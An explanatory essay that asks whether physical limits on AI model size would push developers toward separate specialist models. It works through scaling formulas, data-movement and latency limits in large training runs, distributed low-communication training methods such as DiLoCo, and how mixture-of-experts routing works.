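# Limits on AI model size, and whether they would force a split into specialist systems

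## What the question asks, and how large models are now

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Its developer trains it on a huge amount of text, adjusting the program's internal numbers a little at a time to improve the predictions. The best-known models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are general, meaning that the same model writes software, answers medical questions and proves theorems. Developers have improved them partly by making them larger, which raises the question of what happens if they can't keep doing so. One common answer is that AI models may end up divided into specialists that work together, as people do because nobody masters medicine, law and engineering at once.

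### The argument in three claims

*Why domain specific LLMs won't exist*, a blog post by Simian Words, argues that the industry will build only general models, even though separate models for healthcare, economics and mathematics would seem a natural development. The author finds no specialist model that reliably beats the general models in its own domain, and holds that the general GPT 5.4 has overtaken even Codex, OpenAI's coding model. The post's explanation is that what a model learns from mathematics or computer code carries over to other subjects, so a model trained narrowly lacks reasoning ability that it needs even inside its own field. At the end, however, the author allows that domain-specific models might appear, and cooperate as human professionals do, if the industry hits "some physical limit in model size".

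The evidence in the post is thin (the author cheerfully admits to having asked a chatbot). The reservation is still worth taking apart, because it packs three separate claims into one sentence:

Claim 1: Some constraint caps the size of a model.

Claim 2: The cap binds before one model can do everything that people want of it.

Claim 3: Under the cap, several specialist models do better than one general model.

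The conclusion follows only if all three claims are true. Claim 1 is close to trivial on its own, since the world has a finite number of chips and a finite supply of electricity. The height of the cap matters more, because a cap at a thousand times the present size would not affect anyone planning a model today.

Claim 2 depends on what people want, on engineering, and on how much a developer can improve a model without enlarging it. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched a model called Kimi K3 in July 2026 and a successor with the same number of parameters, K3.1 Pro, in October. The company says the successor makes 65 per cent fewer false statements, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The figure is the developer's own, but it suggests that a model can improve without getting larger.

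Claim 3 is the hard one, and the blog post supports it only with the analogy to human professions. Its reasoning about compounding skills counts against the claim. If mathematics helps with coding, then a coding specialist that skips mathematics loses that help, and a cap on size doesn't restore it. Specialists would do better only if subjects compete for room inside a model of limited size and this crowding does more harm than the loss of shared skills. Whether it does has to be tested by experiment, and the analogy can't settle it. A doctor skips law school because the training takes years and nobody can copy a lawyer's knowledge into her, not because her head lacks room. A developer, by contrast, pays to train a model once and can then copy it as often as it likes.

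A cap on the size of each model favors specialists much more than a cap on the whole project's budget. If no model can exceed one trillion parameters but money, chips and text are plentiful, ten specialists can hold ten trillion parameters between them, while a single general model is limited to one trillion. If money for the whole project is limited instead, the ten specialists have to share it, so each gets a tenth of the training budget that the general model would have had.

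### Four arrangements that people call a split

People use the word "split" for at least four different arrangements, and evidence for one of them often turns up as evidence for another.

The most misleading case is the mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, which is a single model even though its name suggests a group of specialists. Each token, a unit of text of roughly three quarters of an English word, passes through only a few of the model's many parallel blocks, which engineers call experts. Reuters' *Alibaba unveils largest AI model Qwen3.8-Max as competition intensifies* describes the design as dividing work among specialised parts of the system, but the blocks are components of one network, and none of them can answer a question alone. Kimi K3 has 896 experts in this sense and is one general model.

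A developer can also copy a finished general model and train each copy further on a single domain (fine-tuning). Each copy starts with everything the original learned and stays the same size. Moonshot AI seems to have made specialised versions only as a step towards a general model. *Kimi K3*, a set of third-party research notes, reports that the company used reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to train nine versions, divided by domain and level of effort. It then combined their skills through distillation, in which one model learns to imitate others.

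Claim 3 is about separately trained specialist models. Each has its own weights (parameters) and learns mainly one domain from the start. A medical model of this kind would not have had general training on the scale of GPT's or Claude's, and its developer would use the capacity saved for more medical knowledge.

Finally, a program can call several models, send each part of a job to one of them and assemble the answers. The models may be specialists, but they don't have to be. Kimi (2026), Moonshot AI's announcement of K3, describes an analysis of 391 gravitational-wave events by more than twenty "subagents" working at once. These were presumably identical copies of K3 with different instructions.

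### Size, text and compute

A model's size, N, is the number of its parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. D is the number of training tokens. Developers track progress by the loss, which measures the error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. In the usual units, a loss of 1.5 means that the model gave the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 22 per cent. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) uses that loss as a reference point when comparing designs.

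Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the whole run. A simple approximation links the three quantities:

C ≈ 6ND

The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust it takes about four more operations. The formula leaves out some work, notably comparing tokens with one another in long texts, but it is good enough for estimates.

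With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find the balance that gives the lowest loss, which was about 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which was four times as large and had used about the same compute. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters but was trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter, so by this ratio it was far too large for its training.

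Putting D = 20N into the formula gives the size of a compute-optimal model directly:

C ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so N ≈ √(C/120)

This holds for a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. An MoE model has two parameter counts, total parameters (all those it stores) and active parameters (those it uses for one token).

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 of July 2025 makes a good worked example, because Kimi Team reports all the numbers: 1.04 trillion total parameters, 32.6 billion active, and 15.5 trillion training tokens. Compute depends on the active count, so

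C ≈ 6 × (3.26 × 10¹⁰) × (1.55 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

N ≈ √(3.0 × 10²⁴ / 120) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹¹

For the compute used to train K2, the rule gives an optimal dense model size of about 160 billion parameters, slightly smaller than GPT-3. K2 has more than six times that number. A limit that the formula implies for dense models therefore can't be applied directly to MoE models, which now make up most of the largest models with published sizes.

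K2 was also trained on about 475 tokens for each active parameter, far above the 20-token rule, which is now mostly out of date. The rule gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but it doesn't count the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A developer that expects heavy use therefore has good reason to train a smaller model for longer.

### Hard caps and rising costs

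Because the compute-optimal size of a dense model grows with the square root of compute, doubling the size takes four times the compute. With a hundred times K2's compute, the optimal size would be about 1.6 trillion parameters, only ten times what it is at K2's compute.

People use "limit" to mean either a rising cost or a hard cap. When the cost is rising, nothing prevents a developer from doubling the model's size again, but at some point it would rather spend the money on something else. Under a hard cap, no amount of money buys a larger model in the time allowed. The difference is important to the argument about specialists. A developer that reaches a hard cap has money left over that can't buy size, and could spend it on a second and third model, more training text, or more computation for each answer. If the limit is a rising cost, the developer compares prices instead, and cheaper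 chips will raise the size at which it stops.

Rising costs also tend to favour models of different sizes, with a large one for difficult requests and small ones for easy requests, before they favour models for different subjects. Some narrow models already exist because of cost, even though no cap on model size is in sight. In October 2026, PYMNTS's *Meta Raises Its AI Game as Google Opens Gemini 4 Argon* reported that Microsoft and Cloudflare had launched models that choose from fixed options instead of writing text. Microsoft says its model cost 200 times less than OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol in one internal test. Other firms, including the software company JetBrains, released small open models for particular jobs such as coding. Simian Words calls the cost case for domain models weak, but these releases suggest that it dismissed the case too quickly. They are little evidence about Claim 3, though,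 because a firm can prefer a narrow model that is cheaper but no better than the general one.

### The largest disclosed models

Outsiders can't easily tell how close the industry is to any limit because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish parameter counts for their closed models, as Reuters noted in August 2026. Chinese companies do, partly to attract developers to models whose weights anyone can download. The table below therefore shows the largest sizes that companies and outsiders have given, and larger models may well exist.

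| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Who gives the figures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion (dense) | OpenAI, the developer |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | Kimi Team, in a comparison with a rival's open model |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | Kimi Team, the developer |
| Grok 4.5 | by July 2026 | about 1.5 trillion | unknown | Min Choi, an outside claim |
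| Unreleased xAI model | summer 2026 | 2 trillion | unknown | Elon Musk, head of the developer |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Moonshot AI, the developer |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | Alibaba, the developer, through Reuters |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Moonshot AI for the total; Metro Libre for both |
| Ergo | December 2026 | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | Press reports of Amazon's release |

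These figures aren't equally reliable. Moonshot AI's announcement of K3 gives the total parameter count, and the *Kimi K3* model card adds the number of active parameters. Outsiders can check such numbers because the company has released the weights. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), which takes K3's layer structure from the released configuration, gives the same two counts.

The figures for Grok, the model series from Musk's company xAI, are weaker. The Russian article *Она точно лучше Grok 4.5 и может обойти Kimi* (2026) attributes the 1.5 trillion figure to Min Choi, a researcher who was comparing Grok with Kimi K3, and the 2 trillion figure to Musk himself, who was describing a model still in training. Musk is in a position to know the size of his own company's model. But as long as the developers of Claude, GPT-6 and Gemini don't publish the sizes of their models, any number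 for them is an outside claim, including any from Musk, who competes with all three.

Two of the listed models were released after early October 2026, and neither raised the record. The weights of K3.1 Pro came out in November, and the download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, the same as K3. Amazon's Ergo followed on 1 December with 1.1 trillion, according to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026). As of early December 2026, 2.8 trillion appears to be the largest size that the developer of a leading model has published. A pause of a few months is far too short to show that anyone has reached a limit, especially since the total grew 2.7-fold in the year between K2 and K3.

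Kimi K3 stores sixteen times as many parameters as GPT-3 did in 2020, but only 104 billion of them are active for each token, compared with all 175 billion in GPT-3.

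## How large a model can be trained in one run

A single Nvidia H100, a chip that many developers have used for training, would need nearly a century at full speed to do the 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations used to train Kimi K2. Developers therefore train a model on thousands of chips at once, which must keep exchanging results. In a large enough run, the exchange takes longer than the arithmetic. Of all the supposed limits on model size, this one has the best claim to be physical, because one form of it applies no matter how much money a developer has.

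*Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) estimates the largest training run that can be completed in three months. It uses a mathematical model of a training run because a direct test would take millions of chips.

### Four ways to divide the work

Training happens in steps. In each step, the software runs a batch of text, often several million tokens, through the model. It then calculates how each parameter should change to lower the loss (the gradient) and adjusts all the parameters before the next step can begin. Inside the model, the tokens pass through a stack of layers, often about a hundred. Most of the arithmetic in a layer is multiplying a large matrix of parameters by a large matrix of activations, the numbers that represent the tokens at that point.

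Data parallelism splits each batch of text among groups of chips that each hold a full copy of the model. The groups have to combine their gradients at every step, so each group receives about two numbers per parameter per step.

Tensor parallelism splits the parameter matrices across chips. Each chip multiplies its own block, and the chips must add their partial results together after every one or two multiplications. No other method requires chips to communicate so often, so developers mostly use it within small groups of chips connected by very fast links.

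Pipeline parallelism puts different layers of a model on different chips. Only the activations at each boundary have to move between chips, which requires little communication, but the later chips sit idle until the earlier ones finish. Developers reduce this idle time by splitting the batch into pieces and sending them through one after another. In a simple schedule with p stages and m pieces, chips are idle for (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m) of the time. With eight stages, that is 47 per cent for eight pieces and 10 per cent for 64. A newer schedule removes the idle time, but needs about twice as many pieces as stages.

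Expert parallelism exists only in MoE models. Different chips hold different experts, and each token's activations travel to the chip with the expert chosen for that token. If the model uses several experts per token, the chips must also combine the results.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that the list of methods is complete, because one matrix multiplication can only be split along the batch or along the parameter matrix, and anything else means giving different matrices to different chips. Large runs combine the methods because the traffic from each grows with its own number of slices, while the number of chips is the product of all the slice counts. The training run for Falcon-180B, a dense model with 180 billion parameters, used 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism, for a total of 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 chips. These figures come from *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale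 Model Training*, a summary of the paper by Epoch AI, the research organisation where Erdil worked.

### Why small slices leave a chip idle

Data also has to move inside each chip, between its arithmetic units and its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stores the parameters. At 8-bit precision, an H100 can do about 10¹⁵ multiply-and-add operations per second (each counts as two FLOP), while its memory delivers 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second. The chip therefore has to do about 299 of these operations for every byte it moves, or its arithmetic units will have to wait for data. Arithmetic intensity is the ratio of arithmetic to data movement.

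Large matrices make the ratio easy to reach. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows and n columns takes n³ multiply-and-adds. At one byte per number, reading both matrices and writing the answer moves 3n² bytes, so

n³ / 3n² = n/3 operations per byte, and n/3 ≥ 299 requires n ≥ about 900

Below that size, the chip spends part of its time waiting for memory. Runs like Falcon-180B's were well above it, with each chip working on pieces that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate measured 12,288 by 6,144 by 2,048.

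Larger runs get closer to this limit. Doubling the size of a compute-optimal dense model quadruples the training compute, so finishing in the same three months takes four times as many chips. But if the batch size stays the same, each step contains only twice as much arithmetic. Each chip therefore does half as much work per step, in smaller matrices, and has to exchange results more often.

### The latency wall

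Some of the delay is fixed, however little data is involved. Even a tiny matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds on an A100, the H100's predecessor, because starting and finishing the job takes time. A message between chips takes a few microseconds more. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow 9 microseconds for the two together. That is negligible today, when one multiplication in a large training run typically takes between 1 and 10 milliseconds, but adding more chips won't shorten it.

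The limit that follows is simple to derive. A dense model with N parameters needs 20N training tokens under the compute-optimal rule. With B tokens in a batch, training takes 20N/B steps, so in a run of length t each step can last at most

t·B / 20N

A step goes forward through every layer and back again, and the paper counts two matrix multiplications per layer in each direction. Each of them takes at least the latency, so a step can't be shorter than 4 × layers × latency. Fitting this minimum into the time available gives

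N ≤ t·B / (80 × layers × latency)

Epoch AI applies the formula to a three-month run with a batch of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds. Each step then takes at least 4 × 120 × 9 microseconds, or 4.3 milliseconds. Three months is about 7.8 million seconds, enough for 1.8 billion steps and 7.2 × 10¹⁵ tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model could have 360 trillion parameters, which Epoch AI rounds to 400 trillion. Training it would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. This is the latency wall, and a dense model at that limit would be more than 2,000 times the size of GPT-3.

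The wall limits the number of training steps, and therefore the number of tokens. A developer that trains on more tokens per parameter than the compute-optimal rule suggests, as most now do, reaches it with a smaller model. At 200 tokens per parameter, the same 7.2 × 10¹⁵ tokens are enough for only 36 trillion parameters. A developer could get past the wall by training a huge model on fewer tokens than the rule suggests, but the model would be worse than the same compute could otherwise produce. A longer run also allows a larger model, though Epoch AI notes that runs rarely exceed six months because the hardware and methods go out of date.

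### The softer limit

Chips start to sit idle long before a training run reaches the wall. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph place this softer limit at the point where each chip does less than 80 per cent of the useful work it could do alone. Dense models trained on H100s with the standard links of 2024 reach it at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a thousandth of the compute at the wall. Epoch AI equates this to a model with about 15 trillion parameters (the formula √(C/120) gives 13 trillion). A three-month run of that size would need about 2.6 million H100s, even if they all ran at full 16-bit speed. When the paper came out, the largest known run had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a four-hundredth of this limit.

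A developer can go past 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP by paying for more chips, each of which spends more of its time waiting. In the paper's rough estimate, the useful share of each chip's time then falls in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. Eight times as many chips would do between four and five times as much work, which would allow a dense model a little over twice as large. The 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP limit is therefore a rising cost in the previous section's terms, whereas the latency wall is a hard cap.

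Both figures are rough. They depend on the square of the ratio of batch size to number of layers, and the soft limit is even more sensitive to how finely the developer can cut the matrices. The paper claims accuracy only to within one or two orders of magnitude. It also ignores chip failures, which makes its result optimistic.

### Larger batches

Processing more text in each step (a larger batch) would reduce the number of training steps and provide more text per step to divide among the chips. Up to the critical batch size, doubling the batch halves the number of steps needed to reach a given loss, without increasing the total text processed. Beyond that size, extra tokens add little new information to the gradient, so the number of steps falls much more slowly.

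Everything then depends on how fast the critical batch size grows as runs get larger, and in 2024 there was little evidence. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that it grows with the cube root of model size, relying on an older theory about noise in the gradient. By their formula, a dense run at the soft limit could use about 27 million tokens per step. Days before Epoch AI published its summary, Zhang and colleagues (2024) released a measurement in which the critical batch size follows the number of training tokens, D:

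B = 17.75 × D^0.47

For a run at the soft limit, this comes to roughly 100 million tokens per step. When Epoch AI put the new formula into the model, the soft limit rose from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. An even steeper relationship reported by the Chinese company DeepSeek would raise it to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, though the paper calls that rather optimistic.

Later work mostly supports the idea that batches can grow with the amount of training text. *Power Lines* (2025) also finds that the critical batch size follows a power law in training tokens. It quotes Zhang and colleagues' formula with 22.91 in place of 17.75, but this difference matters little next to the exponent. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) cites further work from 2025 in which the growth comes mostly from the extra tokens and only slightly from the larger model. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere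 Optimization* (2026) reports training a small model on 10.4 billion tokens with batches from 256,000 to 2 million tokens. The best loss at each batch size varied by no more than 0.004, so even the largest batch was below the critical size. Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a critical size of about 1 million tokens for a run of that length, so it is, if anything, too cautious, although the two groups used different training methods and different tests for the threshold.

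There is also some doubt about the older theory. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) questions whether gradient noise is a good guide to the critical batch size with current training methods. It instead measures the critical batch size directly during a run, and proposes starting with a small batch and doubling it as the critical size rises.

So 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP now looks low, and something nearer 3 × 10³⁰ is a better guess. It is still a guess because Zhang and colleagues fitted their formula on a model with 302 million parameters, and a dense model at the original soft limit would be more than 40,000 times as large. Larger batches don't stop the number of training steps from growing. If the batch size grows roughly with the square root of the number of tokens, so does the number of steps.

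### Shallower models and faster links

The formula divides by the number of layers, so halving that number doubles the size of the largest model at the wall. Developers have generally added layers as their models grew. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph inferred from the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained for the Chinchilla work that the number of layers rises roughly as model size to the power of 0.27. But those models weren't designed to test whether the extra depth was necessary. If wide, shallow models are nearly as good, both limits would be much higher.

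Newer chips raise the limit only if their memory and links improve along with their arithmetic. The A100's soft limit for dense models is 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, slightly higher than that of the newer and much faster H100, because Nvidia sped up the arithmetic more than the data movement. The table shows what Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated for H100s with better connections. NVLink, Nvidia's fastest link, joins only eight chips in the standard arrangement.

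| H100s with | Soft limit, dense (FLOP) | Soft limit, MoE (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard links | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| All latencies cut tenfold | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| NVLink between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| NVLink between all chips, latencies cut tenfold | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |
| Unlimited network bandwidth, latencies cut tenfold | 9 × 10³¹ | 6 × 10³² |

For dense models, either improvement alone allows training runs 5 to 20 times larger, and the two together allow runs more than 2,000 times larger. The last two rows can lie beyond 2 × 10³¹ because lower latency also moves the wall. Bandwidth is easier to improve. Nvidia's SuperPOD, a product that links many H100 servers together, already had four and a half times the usual bandwidth between servers in 2024. In the paper's simpler calculation, that is enough for latency to become the constraint, at about 3 × 10³⁰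 FLOP. Latency has improved more slowly than any other relevant property of Nvidia's hardware since 2017, according to Epoch AI. A tenfold cut in latency is probably the most that anything like present technology allows, according to the paper.

### What sparsity changes

MoE designs raise the soft limit on standard H100s only from 2 × 10²⁸ to 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. However, the paper's scaling formulas imply that a run at the higher limit would train a model with very roughly 120 trillion total parameters, about 5 trillion of them active. Both figures are more than forty times those of Kimi K3.

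This estimate is less certain than the one for dense models. Sending tokens to different experts leaves each expert with a smaller share of the batch, and therefore thinner matrices. In the paper's formula, sparsity helps only if the critical batch size rises at least as fast as the square root of the ratio of total to active parameters. The authors assume it rises exactly that fast, but say they had little evidence for this. They also assume that every expert receives the same number of tokens and that each token goes to a single expert, both of which make communication less demanding than it usually is.

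Their guess that an MoE model would be trained on 20 tokens per total parameter has held up better. K2, released the following year, was trained on about 15.

### Training one model across distant sites

All these limits assume that every chip finishes a step before any chip starts the next. Epoch AI says the latency wall holds only as long as developers train this way. A family of methods that began at Google DeepMind relaxes this requirement.

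DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication) places a full copy of the model at each of several sites. Each copy trains on its own share of the text for, say, 30 steps without contacting the others. Each site then works out how far its parameters have moved since the last exchange, and the system averages these movements. It applies the average to a shared model as one large correction, with some momentum from earlier corrections, and sends the updated model to every site as the new starting point. Traffic between sites falls about thirtyfold. In a simulation in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025), a model built like DeepSeek-V3 needed 324 gigabits per second between sites to keep its chips computing half the time. With an exchange every 100 steps, it needed 4.3 gigabits per second.

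The copies drift apart between exchanges, which can damage the model. Charles and colleagues measured the damage in dense models of up to 10 billion parameters. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) tested DiLoCo with more sites and longer gaps between exchanges. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team let the sites run at different speeds, while a central program merged updates from whichever sites had sent them.

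| Source | Model | Copies | Steps between exchanges | Result against ordinary training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charles and colleagues | 2.4 billion, dense | 2 | 30 | loss 0.1% lower |
| Charles and colleagues | 2.4 billion, dense | 8 | 30 | loss 1.1% higher |
| Charles and colleagues | 10 billion, dense | 2 | 30 | loss 0.2% lower |
| Charles and colleagues | 10 billion, dense | 4 | 30 | loss 0.3% higher |
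| *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff* | 512 million, dense | 8 to 32 | 15 | loss 2.6% to 4.8% higher |
| *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff* | 512 million, dense | 8 to 32 | 100 | loss 6.7% to 13.4% higher |
| Decoupled DiLoCo Team | 5 billion, dense | 8 | 24 | text tests 69.8 against 70.1 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo Team | 2.8 billion active, MoE | 8 | 24 | text tests 67.9 against 68.4 |

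In Charles and colleagues' fit, a 1.1 per cent higher loss is equivalent to making the model about 11 per cent smaller, which is tolerable for eight sites. By the same conversion, the worst result in the table would be equivalent to losing nearly three quarters of the model, so the gaps between exchanges can't be arbitrarily long.

Charles and colleagues also report that the penalty shrinks as models grow. With eight copies, it fell from 3.9 per cent at 35 million parameters to 1.1 per cent at 2.4 billion. The trend is not entirely consistent, since with four copies the penalty was 0.2 per cent at 4 billion parameters and 0.3 per cent at 10 billion. The comparison with ordinary training also slightly favours DiLoCo, because its momentum step improved the loss even with a single copy, where the method saves no communication. Part of the good result for two copies therefore comes from a better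 training recipe.

Several groups have trained larger models, but their comparisons are weaker. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a dense model of 72 billion parameters trained over ordinary internet connections. Participants exchanged data every 30 steps, compressing what they sent more than 146-fold. The model scored 67.1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, but was behind on HellaSwag, a test of common sense (80.6 against 84.3). The two models had different training text, and Meta's had nearly twice as much, so the scores can't isolate the effect of rare exchanges. *DiLoCoX* (2025) describes training a 107-billion-parameter model over a link of 1 gigabit per second. 0G, a company that promotes decentralised AI, puts that model's loss at 7.7 per cent above that of full synchronisation, in a run of only 4,000 steps on a simulated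 link. *NoLoCo* (2025) removes the exchange among all sites and claims to improve on DiLoCo by up to 4 per cent in perplexity, a measure derived from loss.

Less frequent exchanges between groups of chips also help with chip failures, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph left out. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team simulated 2.4 million chips, close to the number needed for a run at the soft limit, and assumed that each fails about once a year. The cluster spent 40 per cent of its time on useful work under ordinary training that drops failed groups and continues, and 86 per cent when it was split into 16 loosely connected groups. The assumed failure rate is deliberately harsh, but chips would fail constantly at this scale even if the rate were lower.

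Developers have already spread training over several buildings. Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model in more than one data centre, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, though the number of sites and the distances between them are unclear. In April 2026, Google DeepMind reported using Decoupled DiLoCo to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a single run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but Epoch AI expects developers to build much larger single sites first. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, it finds that training by volunteers over the open internet is feasible at the largest scale, but doubts that organisers can gather enough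 chips this decade.

### One loosely connected model or several separate ones

Separate specialist models don't need to communicate with one another during training. Under the soft limit, a developer with eight times as many chips as one run can use efficiently could train eight specialists and keep every chip busy. If it used all the chips to train one general model, it would lose 40 to 50 per cent of their work to waiting. But each specialist would have only an eighth of the chips, so the specialists would have to beat a general model trained with four to five times as much compute as any one of them.

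DiLoCo lets the developer reduce the waiting and still train one general model. But it can't multiply the soft limit by the number of sites, because every site has to hold a complete copy of the model. Extra sites process more text without making room for more parameters. The exchanges inside each layer, which do most to set the soft limit, are as frequent as before. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) partly addresses this by also compressing the traffic between pipeline stages, with a modest penalty, but only in models of up to 1 billion parameters. Extra sites also need extra text in every step. In Charles and colleagues' fit, going from one copy to eight only about doubles the best batch size for the whole system, so eight sites can't usefully process eight times as much text per step.

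At the latency wall, the case for separate models is stronger, because extra chips can train a second model but can't enlarge the first. Spreading a run over distant sites leaves the number of consecutive steps unchanged, unless the method also allows larger batches. DiLoCo seems to allow them (at 10 billion parameters, the fitted optimal batch size is about three times as large with two copies of the model as in ordinary training), which would raise the limit but not remove it. At the rental prices of September 2024, though, a developer would run out of money long before reaching the wall, since even 10³⁰ FLOP, a twentieth of the compute at the wall, would have cost more than a trillion dollars.

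Below the wall, limits on data movement give a developer more reason to reduce communication during one model's training than to split the model into specialists. Training each copy in a DiLoCo run on a separate domain, with no exchange between copies, would eliminate the remaining traffic between sites, but this would save little if two copies that exchange their progress every 30 steps already match ordinary training.

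## How a mixture-of-experts model grows without using all of itself

In a dense model, every added parameter means more arithmetic for every token, so a larger model is always more expensive to train and run. In *The AI Brick Wall*, published in January 2023, Dylan Patel of the chip-industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the practical limit for dense models was between 1 trillion and 10 trillion parameters. A compute-optimal model with 1 trillion parameters would cost about $300 million to train and would occupy 100,000 A100 chips for three months. A model ten times that size would take a hundred times the compute, so it would cost about $30 billion, and training it on a million A100s would still take more than two years.

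This wall was a rising cost, and Patel expected newer chips and methods to move it. Since then, no leading developer seems to have reported a dense model with a trillion parameters. Total sizes passed a trillion because developers switched to MoE models. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters fall inside Patel's range, but a dense model of that size would need 27 times as much arithmetic per token as Kimi K3 does.

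### One token's path through a layer

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers (7,168 in Kimi K2), which each layer updates in two main steps. Attention brings in information from other tokens, then a feed-forward block processes each token separately, multiplying its numbers by large matrices of parameters. In a dense model, every token passes through the whole block. An MoE model replaces that block with a set of experts and a router that selects a few of them for each token.

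The router is itself a small matrix of learned numbers, with one row for each expert. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, use a common version of the calculation. If x is the token's list of numbers and wᵢ is the row for expert i, the expert's score is

sᵢ = σ(wᵢ · x)

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The software picks the K experts with the highest scores and runs only those. The layer's output, y, is the weighted sum of their outputs:

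y = Σ gᵢ fᵢ(x), with gᵢ = sᵢ / Σ sⱼ

Both sums cover only the chosen experts, and fᵢ(x) is expert i's output for the token. Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, and K is 2. Only the first two experts run for this token, with weights of 0.8/1.4 = 0.57 and 0.6/1.4 = 0.43. The next layer has its own experts and its own router, which makes a new selection.

Many models also have a shared expert in each layer that runs for every token. Kimi K2 has one, along with 384 ordinary experts, of which a token uses eight. Kimi Team give enough dimensions to work out where the parameters are. Assuming the usual three matrices per expert, each measuring 7,168 by 2,048, an expert has about 44 million parameters. K2 has 61 layers, all but one of them with experts, so

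384 experts × 60 layers × 44 million ≈ 1.01 trillion parameters

The 23,040 experts hold nearly all of the model's parameters. One token uses 8 × 60 = 480 of them, or about 21 billion parameters. The other roughly 11 billion active parameters are in attention, the shared experts and other parts that every token uses.

Developers can therefore enlarge a model by adding experts without changing K. For example, the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from a South Korean government programme whose builders raised the number of experts per layer from 192 in the previous version to 256. This gave the model 688 billion total parameters, while the number of active parameters stayed at 33 billion.

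| Model | Experts used per token in each layer | Share of experts used | Share of parameters used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 of 256 | 3.1% | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 8 of 384 | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 16 of 896 | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| A.X K2 | 8 of 256 | 3.1% | 4.8% |

By the expert counts in Kimi's announcement, K3 uses a smaller share of its experts for each token than K2 does, but it uses a slightly larger share of its parameters. If all of K3's layers are alike, its total and active parameter counts imply that about 55 billion parameters are used for every token, whichever experts are chosen. That is roughly five times as many as in K2. So Moonshot AI enlarged these shared parameters as well as the pool of experts.

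### Keeping the experts in balance

Unless the routing is balanced, an expert that happens to be slightly better early in training tends to get more tokens, learn more from them and so get even higher routing scores. The other experts get few tokens and stay poorly trained, which leaves the model with far fewer useful parameters than its size suggests. Sarkar and colleagues also link this imbalance to sudden jumps in the loss during training.

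Uneven routing also wastes time. When the experts are spread over many chips, a layer can't finish until the busiest chip does. If one of eight chips receives half of the tokens instead of an eighth, the layer takes four times as long as it would with an even split.

An older remedy adds a penalty for uneven use to the loss, which balances the experts but makes the model somewhat worse at its main task of predicting text. Many newer models instead give each expert an adjustable number called a bias. After every training step, the software raises the bias of experts that received too few tokens and lowers the bias of those that received too many. The software uses the bias to pick experts, but not to weight their outputs. In the example above, a bias of −0.4 on the overused first expert would cut its selection score from 0.8 to 0.4. The second and third experts would run instead, with weights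 of 0.55 and 0.45 calculated from their original scores.

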